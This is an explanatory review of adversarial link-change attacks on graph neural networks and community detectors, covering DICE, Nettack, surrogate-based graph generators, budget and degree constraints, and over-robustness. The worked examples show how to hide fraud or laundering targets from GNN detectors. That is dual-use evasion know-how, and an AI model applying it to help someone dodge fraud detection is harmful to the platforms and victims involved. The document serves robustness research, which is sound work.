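# Adversarial link changes against graph neural networks: how constrained graph generators are built, tested and interpreted

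## Graphs, graph neural networks and why one link can matter

A graph is a set of nodes and the links between pairs of them, and a graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. The nodes may represent people in a social network, accounts that send one another money, or scientific papers that cite one another. A GNN uses the links and any other data about each node to predict things such as a paper's topic or an account's group. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) describes GNNs as the default class of model for data with this relational form.

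Because the predictions depend on the links, anyone who can add or remove a few links may be able to change them. A fraudster might do this to pass for an honest customer, or a dissident group to avoid detection by an authority. Attackers can choose which links to change by a rule of thumb or calculate them from the neural network's parameters. They can also train a constrained graph generator, a model that takes in a graph and outputs a changed version, within limits on how much may change.

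### Graphs and communities

A graph is usually written as an adjacency matrix A, a table with one row and one column per node. The entry Aᵢⱼ is 1 if nodes i and j share a link and 0 otherwise. If links have no direction, the table is symmetric, so changing one link flips two entries. A node's degree is its number of links, which equals the sum of its row. Nodes often also have features, a list of numbers for each node, and these lists form the rows of a second table, X. In Cora, a citation network used as a standard test case, the nodes are 2,708 papers, the 5,429 links are citations, and each paper has 1,433 features that describe the words in it.

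A community is a group of nodes with many links inside the group and few to the rest of the graph. Community detection divides a graph into such groups, usually without overlap. Many detectors look for the division with the highest modularity, a score that compares the links inside the groups with the number to be expected if the same nodes, with the same degrees, had linked up at random. Manatova, Moriano and Camp (2026), in *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks*, give the definition as a sum over pairs of nodes. Grouped by community, it reads

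Q = Σ [ L/m − (S/2m)² ],

where m is the number of links in the whole graph, L the number inside a given community, S the sum of the degrees of that community's nodes, and the sum runs over all communities.

### What a graph neural network computes

A GNN keeps a representation of each node, a list of numbers that starts as the node's features. Each layer combines a node's representation with those of its neighbours, then applies a trained transformation to produce the node's next representation. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) gathered several existing models of this type into one framework, called message passing. The order of the neighbours makes no difference, and all nodes share the same trained weights, so one model can run on graphs of any size.

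The version that recurs most often in the literature on attacks is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Its layer rule is

H⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ( Â H⁽ˡ⁾ W⁽ˡ⁾ ), with Â = D̃^(−1/2) (A + I) D̃^(−1/2).

H⁽ˡ⁾ is the table of representations at layer l, with one row per node, and H⁽⁰⁾ is the feature table X. The identity matrix I links every node to itself, so each node's update includes its own information. D̃ is a diagonal matrix holding each node's degree plus one. W⁽ˡ⁾ contains the trained weights, and σ is a non-linear function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

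Multiplying by Â, the normalised adjacency matrix, replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of its own row and those of its neighbours. In the sum for node i, neighbour j has the weight 1/√((dᵢ+1)(dⱼ+1)), where d is the degree. A neighbour with many links therefore counts for less than one with few.

Kipf and Welling's standard model has two such layers. The first summarises each node's immediate neighbourhood. The second combines those summaries, which brings in information from neighbours of neighbours. A final step called softmax then turns each node's numbers into class probabilities. Because both layers use Â, changing a link can alter the output for nodes that the link does not touch.

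Links can make a network much more accurate. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer GCN scored about 80%, while an ordinary two-layer network that used only the features scored about 56%. Part of the gap is due to the small number of labels. Kipf and Welling trained on only 20 labelled papers per class, which for Cora means 140 of 2,708 papers. Links spread the information in those few labels to other papers, but they can spread false information in the same way.

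### Two triangles and a bridge

A six-node graph is enough to show the effect. Nodes a, b and c form a triangle on the left, nodes d, e and f form another on the right, and a single bridge link joins c to d. The left nodes have the feature 0 and the right nodes have 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example omits the trained weights and the non-linear function, so each node takes the plain average of its own value and its neighbours' values.

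Node c averages three zeros (its own, a's and b's) and a one from d, which gives 0.25. Adding a link from c to e raises the average to 0.4, because two of the five values are now ones. Deleting the link between a and c then raises it to 0.5, because two of the remaining four values are ones. These two link changes move c from the left side to the midpoint, while its own feature stays at 0.

The same changes also make the communities less distinct. Dividing the graph into the two triangles originally gives a much higher modularity than grouping c with the right-hand nodes, but after the changes the two divisions have almost the same modularity.

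| Graph | Plain average at c | Value at c with GCN weights | Modularity, c on the left | Modularity, c on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.357 | 0.122 |
| Link c–e added | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Link a–c also deleted | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.204 | 0.194 |

A second round of averaging spreads the effect of the added link further. In the original graph, node a has the value 0 after one round and about 0.08 after two, because c's first-round value includes a contribution from the right side of the graph. Adding the link c–e raises a's second-round value to about 0.13, although a's own links are unchanged.

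The lower a node's degree, the more a single new link can change its average. If a node averages k values to get x, a new neighbour with the feature 1 raises that average by (1 − x)/(k + 1). For c, the increase is 0.75/5, or 0.15. For a node with 100 neighbours, all with the feature 0 like itself, it is 1/102, or about 0.01. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) also describes high-degree nodes as typically harder to attack. Low degrees are common, though. A paper in Cora has about four links on average, which is much closer to c's degree than to 100.

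A real network then applies trained weights to these averages. Whether a shift of 0.15 changes the predicted class depends on those weights and on how close the node already was to the boundary between classes.

### From hiding communities to attacking networks

Researchers studied deliberate link changes before the GCN existed. In *The impact of unlinkability on adversarial community detection*, Nagaraja (2010) examined how a group of 302 people in a university email network of 1,133 could escape a detector that maximises modularity. Nagaraja considered only added links, reasoning that deletions would disrupt communication within the group. The placement of the links mattered far more than their number. A thousand links between random members and random outsiders hid only about 20% of the group, whereas links from random members to the most central outsiders hid 78% of it, with the added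 links equal to about 1% of the group's existing links. In *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network*, Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2016) proposed DICE ("disconnect internally, connect externally"), a method meant for people without technical training. Given b allowed changes, the group removes d links between its members and adds b − d links to outsiders. (The two changes to node c above are one of each.) In the tests the links were chosen at random, and DICE needed no knowledge of the detector. Its success in hiding the group varied across seven classical detectors, of which Infomap seemed the hardest to evade.

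Attacks on GNNs followed in 2018. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, presented Nettack, which changes links and features so that a GCN misclassifies one chosen node. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, presented RL-S2V, an agent that learns by trial and error to add or delete links one at a time. The survey *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018) treats the two as concurrent work. Both attacked classifiers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Community Detection by Hiding Individuals*, joined research on GNN attacks with research on hiding from community detection. Their constrained graph generator hides chosen people from GNN-based community detection. They illustrate this with a drawing of a transaction network in which two targets belong to a money-laundering group.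 After one link is deleted, the detector places one target among customers with good credit, and exposing the other no longer casts suspicion on both.

### When the graph changes and what the attacker knows

An attacker can change the graph before or after the victim model is trained. In evasion, the victim learns from the clean graph and then runs with fixed weights on the changed graph. In poisoning, the victim learns from the changed graph. Poisoning is harder to solve because every candidate change also alters the trained weights. The attacker has to find the graph G′ that does the most damage to a model whose weights best fit G′.

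For node classification, the line between evasion and poisoning is less clear than these definitions suggest. The task is usually transductive, meaning the nodes to be predicted are already in the graph during training, without their labels. Changing the part of the graph used for testing therefore also changes the training data. Zügner and colleagues concluded that evasion, which keeps the model's weights fixed, is unrealistic in this setting and that the attacked model has to be retrained on the changed graph. Ngo and colleagues measure both cases by first running the old model on each changed graph, then retraining the model on that graph and testing it again.

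Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In the terms of Ngo and colleagues, a white-box attacker has full access to the model's parameters and the labels. A grey-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the model, and can use them to train a surrogate model that approximates the victim. A black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the labels.

"Black-box" is the loosest of these terms. Dai and colleagues split it into three cases: the attacker sees the victim's predictions and its confidence in them, sees only the predicted labels, or can query the victim on some examples but must attack others. Li and colleagues also call their attack black-box, but their attacker gets no response from the real detector. The attacker does have the whole graph and its features, and trains a surrogate on them. In practice this resembles the grey-box case, except that community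 detection has no labels to reveal. Two black-box success rates may therefore reflect quite different advantages, so comparing them requires knowing what each attacker could read and query.

Published sources also sometimes classify the same attack differently. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) lists RL-S2V in its overview table as suitable for both evasion and poisoning, whereas Zügner and colleagues write that it does not consider poisoning. Dai and colleagues define their problem for a classifier that has already been trained, which fits evasion.

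### The network as victim and as tool

A GNN can be the victim of an attack, meaning the model whose output the attacker wants to change. An attacker can also use a GNN to help decide which links to change.

The original tests of DICE used no GNN, either as the victim or in the attack. Manatova and colleagues extend DICE with rules that take node features into account and apply it against GNN-based detectors, so the victim is a trained network and the attack is a heuristic. RL-S2V uses one GNN as the victim classifier and another to score the nodes between which the agent might add or delete a link. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) describes a later agent, ReWatt, that uses a GCN in the same way. The 2020 attack uses a GCN in its surrogate, which belongs to the attacker but is meant to behave like the victim.

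Results should be interpreted differently for the two roles. If a GNN gives wrong answers after random or rule-based link changes, the weakness lies in the victim, since the attacker used no learned method. If a trained generator does better than DICE against the same victim, the difference is due to the generator. A failed attack is weaker evidence than either, because a better tool might have found the links that this one missed. When a surrogate shares its architecture with the victim, part of the attack's success may come from that similarity, and only tests on victims with different architectures can show how much.

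## Defining the test: the attacker's aim, knowledge and permitted changes

A robustness test starts from two decisions: what the attacker wants, and which changed graphs the attacker may produce. Researchers usually write both into one optimisation problem. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking and Securing Community Detection*, the successor to the 2020 attack on community detection, state it as

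minimise L( f(G′), C⁺ ) subject to Q(G, G′) < ε.

Here f is the detector, G the original graph, G′ the changed graph and C⁺ the target set. L measures how well the detector still picks out the targets. Q measures the distance between the original and changed graphs, and ε is the largest distance allowed.

Li and colleagues' 2020 version maximizes L on the changed graph minus L on the original. They describe the aim as the largest possible drop in detection performance, so the formula matches their description only if a higher L means worse detection. Apart from the sign, the two problems are the same, because the score on the original graph is constant and does not affect the choice of G′.

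### Aims and who has them

In Li and colleagues' test, the attacker aims to have the members of C⁺ assigned to different communities. In their examples, these members are money launderers or people protecting their privacy in a social network.

Silvestri, Gabrielli and colleagues (2025), in *Community Membership Hiding via Gradient-based Optimization*, consider a single node u that wants to leave its community. Their examples are members of political or religious groups who fear surveillance and discrimination. The node succeeds if its old and new communities, leaving out u itself, have a similarity of at most τ, a threshold the tester picks between 0 and 1. With τ = 0, the two communities may have no other member in common. Suppose node c in the six-node graph starts in the community {a, b, c} and the detector then merges all six nodes into one community. If similarity means shared members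 divided by all members, it is 2/5, so c is hidden at τ = 0.5 but exposed at τ = 0.3. A node can also meet the definition by cutting all its links, but it then leaves the network as well as its community. Silvestri and colleagues set such solutions aside and report that none came up in their experiments.

An attacker may also want to break up a whole community, so that the detector no longer returns it as a single group. The email group in Nagaraja's study and the users of DICE had this aim, and a fraud ring would too. This requires more than separating a few individuals, because the detector can assign them to other groups while the rest of their community stays intact.

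In node classification the usual aim is to flip one node's label. Zügner and colleagues maximise the gap

max over c ≠ c_old of ( ln Z_c − ln Z_c_old ),

where Z_c is the probability the network gives the target for class c and c_old is its original class. A positive gap means that the label has flipped. Spammers and fraudsters are the attackers they have in mind. The same idea extends to whole graphs. Tang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Hierarchical Graph Pooling Neural Networks*, attack models that assign one label to an entire graph, a task with uses in malware detection.

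Other attacks target link prediction, in which a model estimates which absent links are likely to exist. For example, two business partners who keep their relationship off the record might change the links around them until the model no longer predicts a link between them. They cannot delete the link they want to hide, because it is not in the graph.

Success at one of these aims is weak evidence of success at the others. In the earlier example, the two changes to node c move it to the midpoint between the groups, but a and b remain together, as do d, e and f.

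### What the attacker can see

The same objective can be easy or hard depending on how much of f the attacker can observe. Li and colleagues justify giving their attacker no feedback by noting that social networks run community detection in the background, for purposes such as advertising. Silvestri and colleagues let the attacker run the detector and read its output but not inspect its internal workings. This is a large advantage because their method can check the communities after every modification and stop as soon as the node is hidden. Ngo and colleagues chose the grey-box setting for their 2026 benchmark as a compromise between realism and the power to expose weaknesses.

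Most of these attackers also know the whole graph, which few real users of a social network do. Zügner and colleagues defend the assumption as a worst case, and they also tested attackers who knew only part of the graph.

### Limits on how many links change

The commonest limit is a total count:

Σ |Aᵢⱼ − A′ᵢⱼ| ≤ Δ, summed over pairs with i < j.

A limit on the total number of changes is easy to state and check, and Ngo and colleagues still use it in 2026, adding feature changes to the count. Its weakness is that it weights every link equally. Deleting the only link between two communities counts the same as deleting one of a hundred links inside a dense group. The limit also treats ten changes at one node the same as one change at each of ten nodes.

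This second weakness is serious when the budget is a percentage of all links. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) point out that a 5% budget on the citation network Cora-ML allows 798 changes, while most of its nodes have fewer than three links. That figure appears to count each link twice, once in each direction, since Zügner and colleagues list 7,981 links for Cora-ML, and 5% of that is 399. Even 399 changes are about 70 times the average degree of 5.68, and enough to remove every link from at least 199 nodes. Attackers do concentrate their changes in this way. When Gosch and colleagues attacked a GCN on Cora-ML with budgets of 10% and 25%, a majority of the successfully attacked nodes had received more changes than they originally had links.

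To fix this, they also cap the number of changes at each node, alongside the total. In most of their experiments, a node of degree d can be part of at most d/2 changes, rounded down, and a change is permitted only if both of its end nodes have allowance left. In the six-node graph, c has three links and so an allowance of one. The attacker can add the link from c to e but cannot then delete the link from a to c. On Cora-ML, the rule allows most nodes one change or none.

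A cap per node limits only direct changes, so an attacker can still influence a target through nearby links that count against other nodes' allowances. The cap also allows many changes at hubs, such as 50 at a node with 100 links.

### Limits on which links change

A limit on the number of changed links does not show whether the attacker could plausibly make those changes. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) specifies a set F of node pairs that the attacker may change. The attacker may delete existing links in F and add missing ones, up to a total of Δ changes and a separate cap for each node. If F contains exactly the existing links, the attacker can only delete links. If F contains every pair, the attacker can add or delete any link within those limits.

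Zügner and colleagues allow a link to be changed only if it touches at least one node in a set of attacker nodes. In a direct attack, the only attacker node is the target itself. In an influencer attack, the set excludes the target, as when a fraudster hijacks some accounts to alter the prediction for another. This rule is reasonable for payments, which need only a sender, but it gives the attacker too much freedom to add friendships, which the other person has to accept.

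Niu and colleagues instead confine each target's changes to its k-step neighbourhood, arguing that attackers can usually act only close to themselves. With k = 1, node c cannot add a link to e, which is two steps away; with k = 2 it can. A wider neighbourhood made every attack they compared more effective. However, an attacker may not control every nearby link. Li and colleagues, who set no such limit, show an example from a coauthor network in which their generator separates two researchers by deleting a link that involves neither of them, so the two could not have made the change themselves. The example is still a valid finding about the detector, but it is poor evidence that individuals can hide.

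### Limits on the shape of the graph

Someone looking for tampering might compare overall statistics of the graph, and Zügner and colleagues therefore require the degree distribution to stay nearly the same. Their test assumes that degrees follow a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree x is proportional to x^(−α). It has three steps:

1. Estimate α for the original graph, for the changed graph, and for the two lists of degrees combined. Nodes below a chosen minimum degree do not enter the calculation.
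2. Compute how likely the observed degrees are if both graphs share one α, and how likely they are if each has its own.
3. Take twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods, written Λ, and accept the changed graph only if Λ is below about 0.004.

The threshold of 0.004 is very strict. A conventional test at the 5% level would call the two graphs different only when Λ exceeded 3.84. With the stricter threshold, 95% of pairs of degree lists drawn from the same power law would fail. Zügner and colleagues chose it because they imagined an investigator who would rather check many unmodified graphs than miss a manipulated one.

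Li and colleagues cite an earlier study to argue that power laws are rare in real networks. They also object that preserving a power law is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change to go unnoticed. The first objection casts more doubt on the threshold's exact meaning than on the idea behind it, because a large shift in degrees will usually change the estimate of α even when a power law fits poorly.

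The greater problem is that the degree constraint is insufficient. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, note that an attacker can rewire the whole graph without changing any node's degree by repeatedly picking two links at random and exchanging their end points. In the six-node graph, a single exchange that replaces a–b and e–f with a–e and b–f breaks both triangles but leaves every degree unchanged, so Λ is exactly zero.

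Tang and colleagues found a milder version of this in real data. Across six collections of graphs, mostly of molecules, their attack left the degree distributions close to the originals. But two measures of larger structure, one of hierarchy and one of communities, differed significantly from the originals in every collection, with no p-value above 0.0032. These p-values do not measure how much the larger structure changed.

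A graph distance tries to capture more of the structure in one number. Tang and colleagues use a form of DeltaCon, which first scores how strongly each pair of nodes is connected through short paths and then compares the scores:

S ≈ I + εA + ε²A², distance = √( Σ (√Sᵢⱼ − √S′ᵢⱼ)² ).

(Their paper prints the last term of S without the square on A.) In this formula ε is a small weight, not the limit in the attacker's problem. The term εA covers direct links, and ε²A² covers two-step paths. If ε is large enough, a change that creates or destroys many two-step paths counts as larger than one that affects few.

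However, their experiments used a weight of 0.0001, so paths hardly affect the distance. Each changed link adds about 0.0002 to the sum under the root, wherever it lies, and the two-step terms are thousands of times smaller. Their limit of 0.25 on the distance is therefore in effect a cap of about 310 changed links, while graphs in Mutagenicity, one of their collections, average only 31 links. The attack stayed far inside the limit in the main test, where it disturbed only 5% of the nodes, but DeltaCon is unlikely to constrain an attacker at these settings.

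### The perturbation loss of 2020

Li and colleagues measure drift through the eyes of a graph neural network. Their perturbation loss compares each node's representation before and after the attack:

L_perturb = Σᵥ KL( ENC(v|G) ‖ ENC(v|G′) ), with KL(P‖Q) = Σⱼ Pⱼ log(Pⱼ/Qⱼ).

ENC(v|G) is the representation of node v computed on graph G, and the outer sum runs over all nodes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical.

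The local version takes the representations from a two-layer GCN:

H = Â σ( Â X W⁽⁰⁾ ) W⁽¹⁾.

Two nodes count as similar here if their neighbourhoods are similar. A link between two nodes that are both more than two steps from v does not affect v's representation. The paper prints this formula without a softmax, but KL divergence requires non-negative numbers that sum to one, so an implementation has to add the softmax.

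For the global version Li and colleagues use personalised PageRank, which scores the influence of one starting node on every other node. If s is a row of zeros with a 1 at the starting node, the scores π satisfy

π = αs + (1 − α)πÂ, and therefore π = αs( I − (1 − α)Â )⁻¹.

This α is a restart rate, unrelated to the power-law exponent. One can picture a walker who at every step either jumps back to the start, with probability α, or follows a link. (The weights in Â do not quite sum to one, so the scores are not exact probabilities.) A high α keeps the influence near the start and a low one spreads it across the graph. Computing π from every node in turn gives a table Π of influence scores, and the representations become

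H = softmax( Π X W ).

Now a link change anywhere in the same connected part of the graph can shift v's representation, if only slightly.

The six-node graph shows how the loss differs from the other limits. In the table below, each node's representation is the average of the features around it and serves as the probability that the node belongs on the right.

| Change | Links changed | Most changes at one node | Degrees, sorted | Modularity of the original triangles | Simplified loss |
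|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0.357 | 0 |
| Add c–e | 1 | 1 | 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 0.250 | 0.34 |
| Add c–e, delete a–c | 2 | 2 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 0.204 | 0.42 |
| Replace a–b and e–f with a–e and b–f | 4 | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0.071 | 1.62 |

The exchange of end points has by far the highest loss, although it would pass the degree test. About 0.29 of the first change's loss of 0.34 comes from node e, which is not a target but has gained a neighbour from the other side. The sum covers every node, so the generator does best with links that move the targets while disturbing few other nodes.

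The perturbation loss depends on the weights of the attacker's surrogate model, so a change that the surrogate is insensitive to adds little to the loss, even if a human investigator would spot it at once. The loss also penalises changes to the targets' representations, which the attack needs in order to succeed. Li and colleagues report that their generator has a lower perturbation loss than its rivals, and add that this is unsurprising because their method takes the loss into account when it selects links. Niu and colleagues dropped the loss in 2025 and kept only the count and the neighbourhood.

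### Hard limits and penalties

An attack can enforce a limit strictly or only penalize changes that exceed it. The simplest strict method is to remove forbidden changes from consideration. Before each step, Nettack lists the changes that touch an attacker node and keep Λ below the threshold, then picks the best of those. A neural network can do the same with a mask that stops it from choosing certain links. To limit the number of links, the 2020 generator draws exactly as many as are permitted.

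Projection suits attacks that follow gradients. PR-BCD, which Gosch and colleagues extend in the adversarial-training paper, gives each possible link change a value between 0 and 1 and adjusts the values to increase the damage. After each adjustment, it replaces them with the nearest set of values whose sum is within the budget. Per-node caps make that set much harder to find. The extended attack, LR-BCD, therefore goes through the changes from highest value to lowest and accepts each one that fits within the total budget and the caps on both end nodes. It repeats this selection at the end with whole changes, so the final graph respects every cap.

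A penalty multiplies the drift by a weight λ and adds it to the quantity the attacker minimises. Li and colleagues treat the perturbation loss this way, so the constraint Q < ε in their problem statement strictly limits the count but only discourages drift. Silvestri and colleagues similarly allow at most β changes to the node's links and add a penalty that favours using fewer.

Penalties work with any measure that has a gradient, including those with no quick projection. But λ only weights drift against damage, so the tester learns how much drift results only after running the attack. Two attacks with the same λ may drift by very different amounts, and comparing their success is unfair unless the tester reports the drift of each. A strict limit holds all attacks to the same maximum drift.

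Proofs of robustness also need a strict definition of which graphs are permitted. Liu and colleagues call a network robust for a node if its prediction for that node stays the same on every permitted graph.

### When the change alters the true answer

All of these limits are meant to keep the changed graph close enough to the original that the right answer stays the same. A person can check this for an image by looking at it, since a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, but nobody can check a graph this way. A few new links may be good evidence that a node belongs to a different class, in which case a network that changes its prediction has not made a mistake.

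In *Revisiting Robustness*, Gosch and colleagues measured how often added links change a node's most likely class. They generated graphs of 1,000 nodes in two classes, with a link probability of 0.63% within a class and 0.15% between classes, chosen to resemble Cora. The features of the two classes overlapped, and a parameter K set the distance between the class averages. Because the researchers knew how the graphs were generated, they could compute the most likely class of any node before and after an attack. They then linked new nodes to members of the opposite class and checked whether each new node's most likely class had changed.

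| Links added to the node | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| As many as its degree | 55.4% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Its degree plus 2 | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

At K = 1, the features alone identify the class 68.4% of the time and adding the links raises this to 91.7%, so much of the evidence comes from the links and a few false ones can reverse it. At K = 5, the features are almost enough to identify the class on their own. The problem is therefore worst where a graph neural network is most useful. The figures also support a cap on link changes per node, though a cap does not fully solve the problem. Nodes in these graphs have about four links on average, so a cap of half the degree would typically permit two changes, and at K = 1 two changes alter the correct class for a quarter of nodes.

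Gosch and colleagues address this problem by adding a reference classifier, which stands for the right answer, to their definitions. A changed graph is adversarial only if the network was right before the change, the reference answer stays the same, and the network's answer changes. The opposite fault, which they call over-robustness, occurs when the reference answer changes and the network's does not. With a budget equal to each node's degree and K = 0.5, over-robustness made up 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness under a deliberately weak attack, and 11.4% under Nettack. Model rankings stayed the same when the attack was strong but could change when it was weak. Real data has no reference classifier. On Cora-ML, the researchers found that the typical node with a single link kept its predicted class through more than ten changes, but they could only conjecture that some of this stability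 is excessive.

Whether such stability is a fault depends on what the label means. If an account's class describes its present behaviour, new links may show that the behaviour has changed, in which case the prediction should change too. But a fraudster who buys links to honest customers is still a fraudster, so the detector's operator would want the model to keep predicting fraud, even though "honest" may be the best inference from the altered graph.

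The question is more acute in community detection, because links usually define the communities. After the two changes to node c, moving c to the right-hand group gives almost the same modularity as keeping it on the left. A detector that moves c has made at most a marginal error, and with one more change it might make none. People who want to hide succeed whether or not the new grouping is a good one, but anyone judging the detector should compare the original and new groupings on the changed graph, using the detector's own measure. If the original still scores clearly better, the detector has failed to find the better grouping. If it does not, the attack has changed the communities, and any detector using that measure should be expected to change its grouping too.

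## Building a stand-in for the hidden community detector

An attacker needs a way to tell whether changing a link helped. Li and colleagues assume that the platform's detector gives no feedback, so their attacker trains a surrogate on the same graph and attacks the surrogate instead.

Community detection has no labels, so the surrogate has to learn from a score that measures how good a grouping is. The score must change smoothly as nodes shift between communities, because neural networks learn by following gradients. Li and colleagues chose the normalised cut, a popular measure in community detection. They assume that a good grouping by this measure will be close to whatever the hidden detector finds.

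### From cut links to a training loss

The cut of a community is the number of links that leave it, and its volume is the sum of its nodes' degrees. The normalised cut divides one by the other and averages over the K communities:

Ncut = (1/K) Σₖ cutₖ / volₖ.

It is 0 if no link crosses between communities and 1 if every link does. Dividing by volume matters because a plain count of cut links favors splitting off poorly connected nodes. Separating a node with one link from the rest cuts only that link, but the node's ratio is then 1/1, the worst possible.

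In the six-node graph, each triangle has a volume of 7 and one link leaves it, so the score is 1/7, or about 0.14. Adding the link c–e raises both volumes to 8 and both cuts to 2, so the score rises to 0.25. Deleting a–c from the original graph leaves the cut at 1 but reduces the left-hand volume to 5, so the score becomes (1/5 + 1/7)/2, or about 0.17.

| Graph | Normalised cut, c on the left | Normalised cut, c on the right |
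|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.143 | 0.350 |
| Link c–e added | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| Link a–c deleted | 0.171 | 0.222 |
| Both changes | 0.292 | 0.212 |

Deleting the link a–c makes the original grouping's score 20% worse, but that grouping still scores better than the alternative, so the deletion hasn't hidden anyone. Putting c on the right scores better only when both changes are made. A rise in the surrogate's loss therefore does not prove that an attack succeeded.

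To train a network on this score, Li and colleagues write it with an assignment matrix C, which has a row for each node and a column for each community. Cᵢₖ is 1 if node i belongs to community k and 0 otherwise. If Cₖ is the k-th column and D the diagonal matrix of degrees, then CₖᵀDCₖ is the volume of community k. CₖᵀACₖ counts the links inside it twice, once from each end. Every other link end in the volume belongs to a link that leaves, so the cut is the difference between the two, and

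Ncut = 1 − (1/K) Σₖ CₖᵀACₖ / CₖᵀDCₖ.

The left triangle has three internal links, which gives 1 − 6/7 = 1/7 as before. Li and colleagues drop the constant 1 and minimise what remains. Niu and colleagues keep it by using D − A in the numerator instead of A. Both versions train a network in the same way because the gradient of a constant is zero.

### The penalty and what it has to prevent

A network outputs probabilities, so the entries of C can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, but the derivation is exact only if every entry is 0 or 1. The expected volume of community k is the sum of Cᵢₖdᵢ over all nodes i, where dᵢ is the degree of node i. CₖᵀDCₖ squares the probabilities, so it gives a smaller number when they are fractional.

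The difference has a large effect on what the network can learn. With D − A in the numerator, the numerator for community k equals

Cₖᵀ(D − A)Cₖ = Σ (Cᵢₖ − Cⱼₖ)², summed over all links i–j.

If all nodes have the same probabilities, every term is zero and the score is perfect, even though the network has found no communities. In *Spectral Clustering with Graph Neural Networks for Graph Pooling*, Bianchi, Grattarola and Alippi (2019) describe two such solutions for a closely related loss, in which the network either puts all nodes into one community or spreads every node evenly across all communities. They add that graph convolution makes the problem worse, because averaging over neighbours makes nodes more alike.

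Li and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the loss:

γ ‖ (K/N) CᵀC − I ‖².

N is the number of nodes, γ is a weight, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. An off-diagonal entry of CᵀC measures how much two communities overlap, so shrinking it pushes each node towards a single community. When each node belongs to one community, the diagonal entries are the community sizes, and the penalty is zero only when every community has N/K nodes.

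The penalty is K − 1 for the even spread and K(K − 1) for a single community, so its strength depends on K. Li and colleagues set γ to 0.1 and K to 10, which gives an even spread a loss of 0.9, more than any reasonable grouping would have. With K = 2, the loss is only 0.1. On the six-node graph, that is lower than the 0.143 for the correct division into two triangles, so minimizing the loss would not produce that division. A tester who changes K therefore needs to reconsider γ as well.

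Li and colleagues describe their design as similar, apart from the penalty, to *GAP* (Nazi, Hang and colleagues, 2019), which trains a network to divide graphs into balanced parts. The denominators also differ. GAP divides the expected cut by the expected volume, so an even spread over two communities has a ratio of 0.5 instead of 0. Because the cut term already discourages such a spread, GAP needs only a simpler penalty on unequal expected sizes.

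### The network and its training

The surrogate has four trained layers. Two graph-convolution layers produce the node representations H. Two ordinary dense layers, which treat each node separately, then turn H into one number per community, and a softmax gives the probabilities:

C = softmax( σ( H W₁ ) W₂ ).

The graph-convolution layers output 32 and then 16 numbers per node, and the first dense layer outputs 32. On a coauthor network with 305 features per author and K = 10, the model has about 11,000 weights, regardless of the number of authors. During training, dropout switches off 30% of the dense layer's units at random so that the model does not rely too heavily on any one. Niu and colleagues kept the same layer sizes and γ in 2025.

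In one variant, Li and colleagues replace the averaging over neighbours with personalised PageRank influence scores. These scores take a lot of computation on a large graph. The larger coauthor network in the paper has 20,814 nodes and 119,854 links, but a full table of influence between its nodes has 433 million entries and must be recomputed for every changed graph. Li and colleagues describe the variant as free of overhead because the perturbation loss can use the same representations, but this is true only of the loss.

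Li and colleagues alternate between training the surrogate and the generator. In each round, the generator proposes a changed graph, and the surrogate updates its weights using both the clean graph and the changed one. The surrogate's new output then guides the generator's next update. Because the surrogate keeps learning from changed graphs, a change that works against only one set of weights does not stay effective for long.

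Li and colleagues also recommend training the surrogate alone before the rounds begin, which they say gives better results and faster convergence. They also suggest giving a node's own features a separate weight matrix instead of linking each node to itself. In a standard GCN, the features of a node with d links to other nodes have a weight of 1/(d + 1) in its own update, so adding the link c–e lowers c's weight on itself from 1/4 to 1/5. With a separate matrix, this contribution no longer depends on the degree, which makes the clean and changed graphs easier to handle together. They report no figures for either measure.

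Niu and colleagues train the surrogate only on the clean graph and keep its weights fixed during the attack, which is simpler and gives the attacker a steady target. However, this amounts to an evasion attack, which assumes a fixed detector, and a platform may well retrain its detector from scratch on the changed graph. The final test should therefore use a newly trained detector, however the attacker trains the surrogate. Li and colleagues do separate the surrogate from the model under attack, which gave their generator no feedback even in the results they report as success against the surrogate. The attacked model in those results still shares the surrogate's architecture and loss, so this is the easiest case for the attacker.

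### Modularity as the training target

The normalised cut is not the only measure that can train such a network. Tsitsulin, Palowitch and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Clustering with Graph Neural Networks*, introduced Deep Modularity Networks (DMoN), which also produce C with a graph-convolution network and a softmax but aim for high modularity. Their layers, like those of Bianchi and colleagues, have separate weights for a node's own features. In matrix form, modularity is

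Q = (1/2m) Σₖ CₖᵀBCₖ, with Bᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ − dᵢdⱼ/2m.

Each entry of B is the comparison with random linking for one pair of nodes. DMoN minimises

−Q + (√K/N) ‖s‖ − 1,

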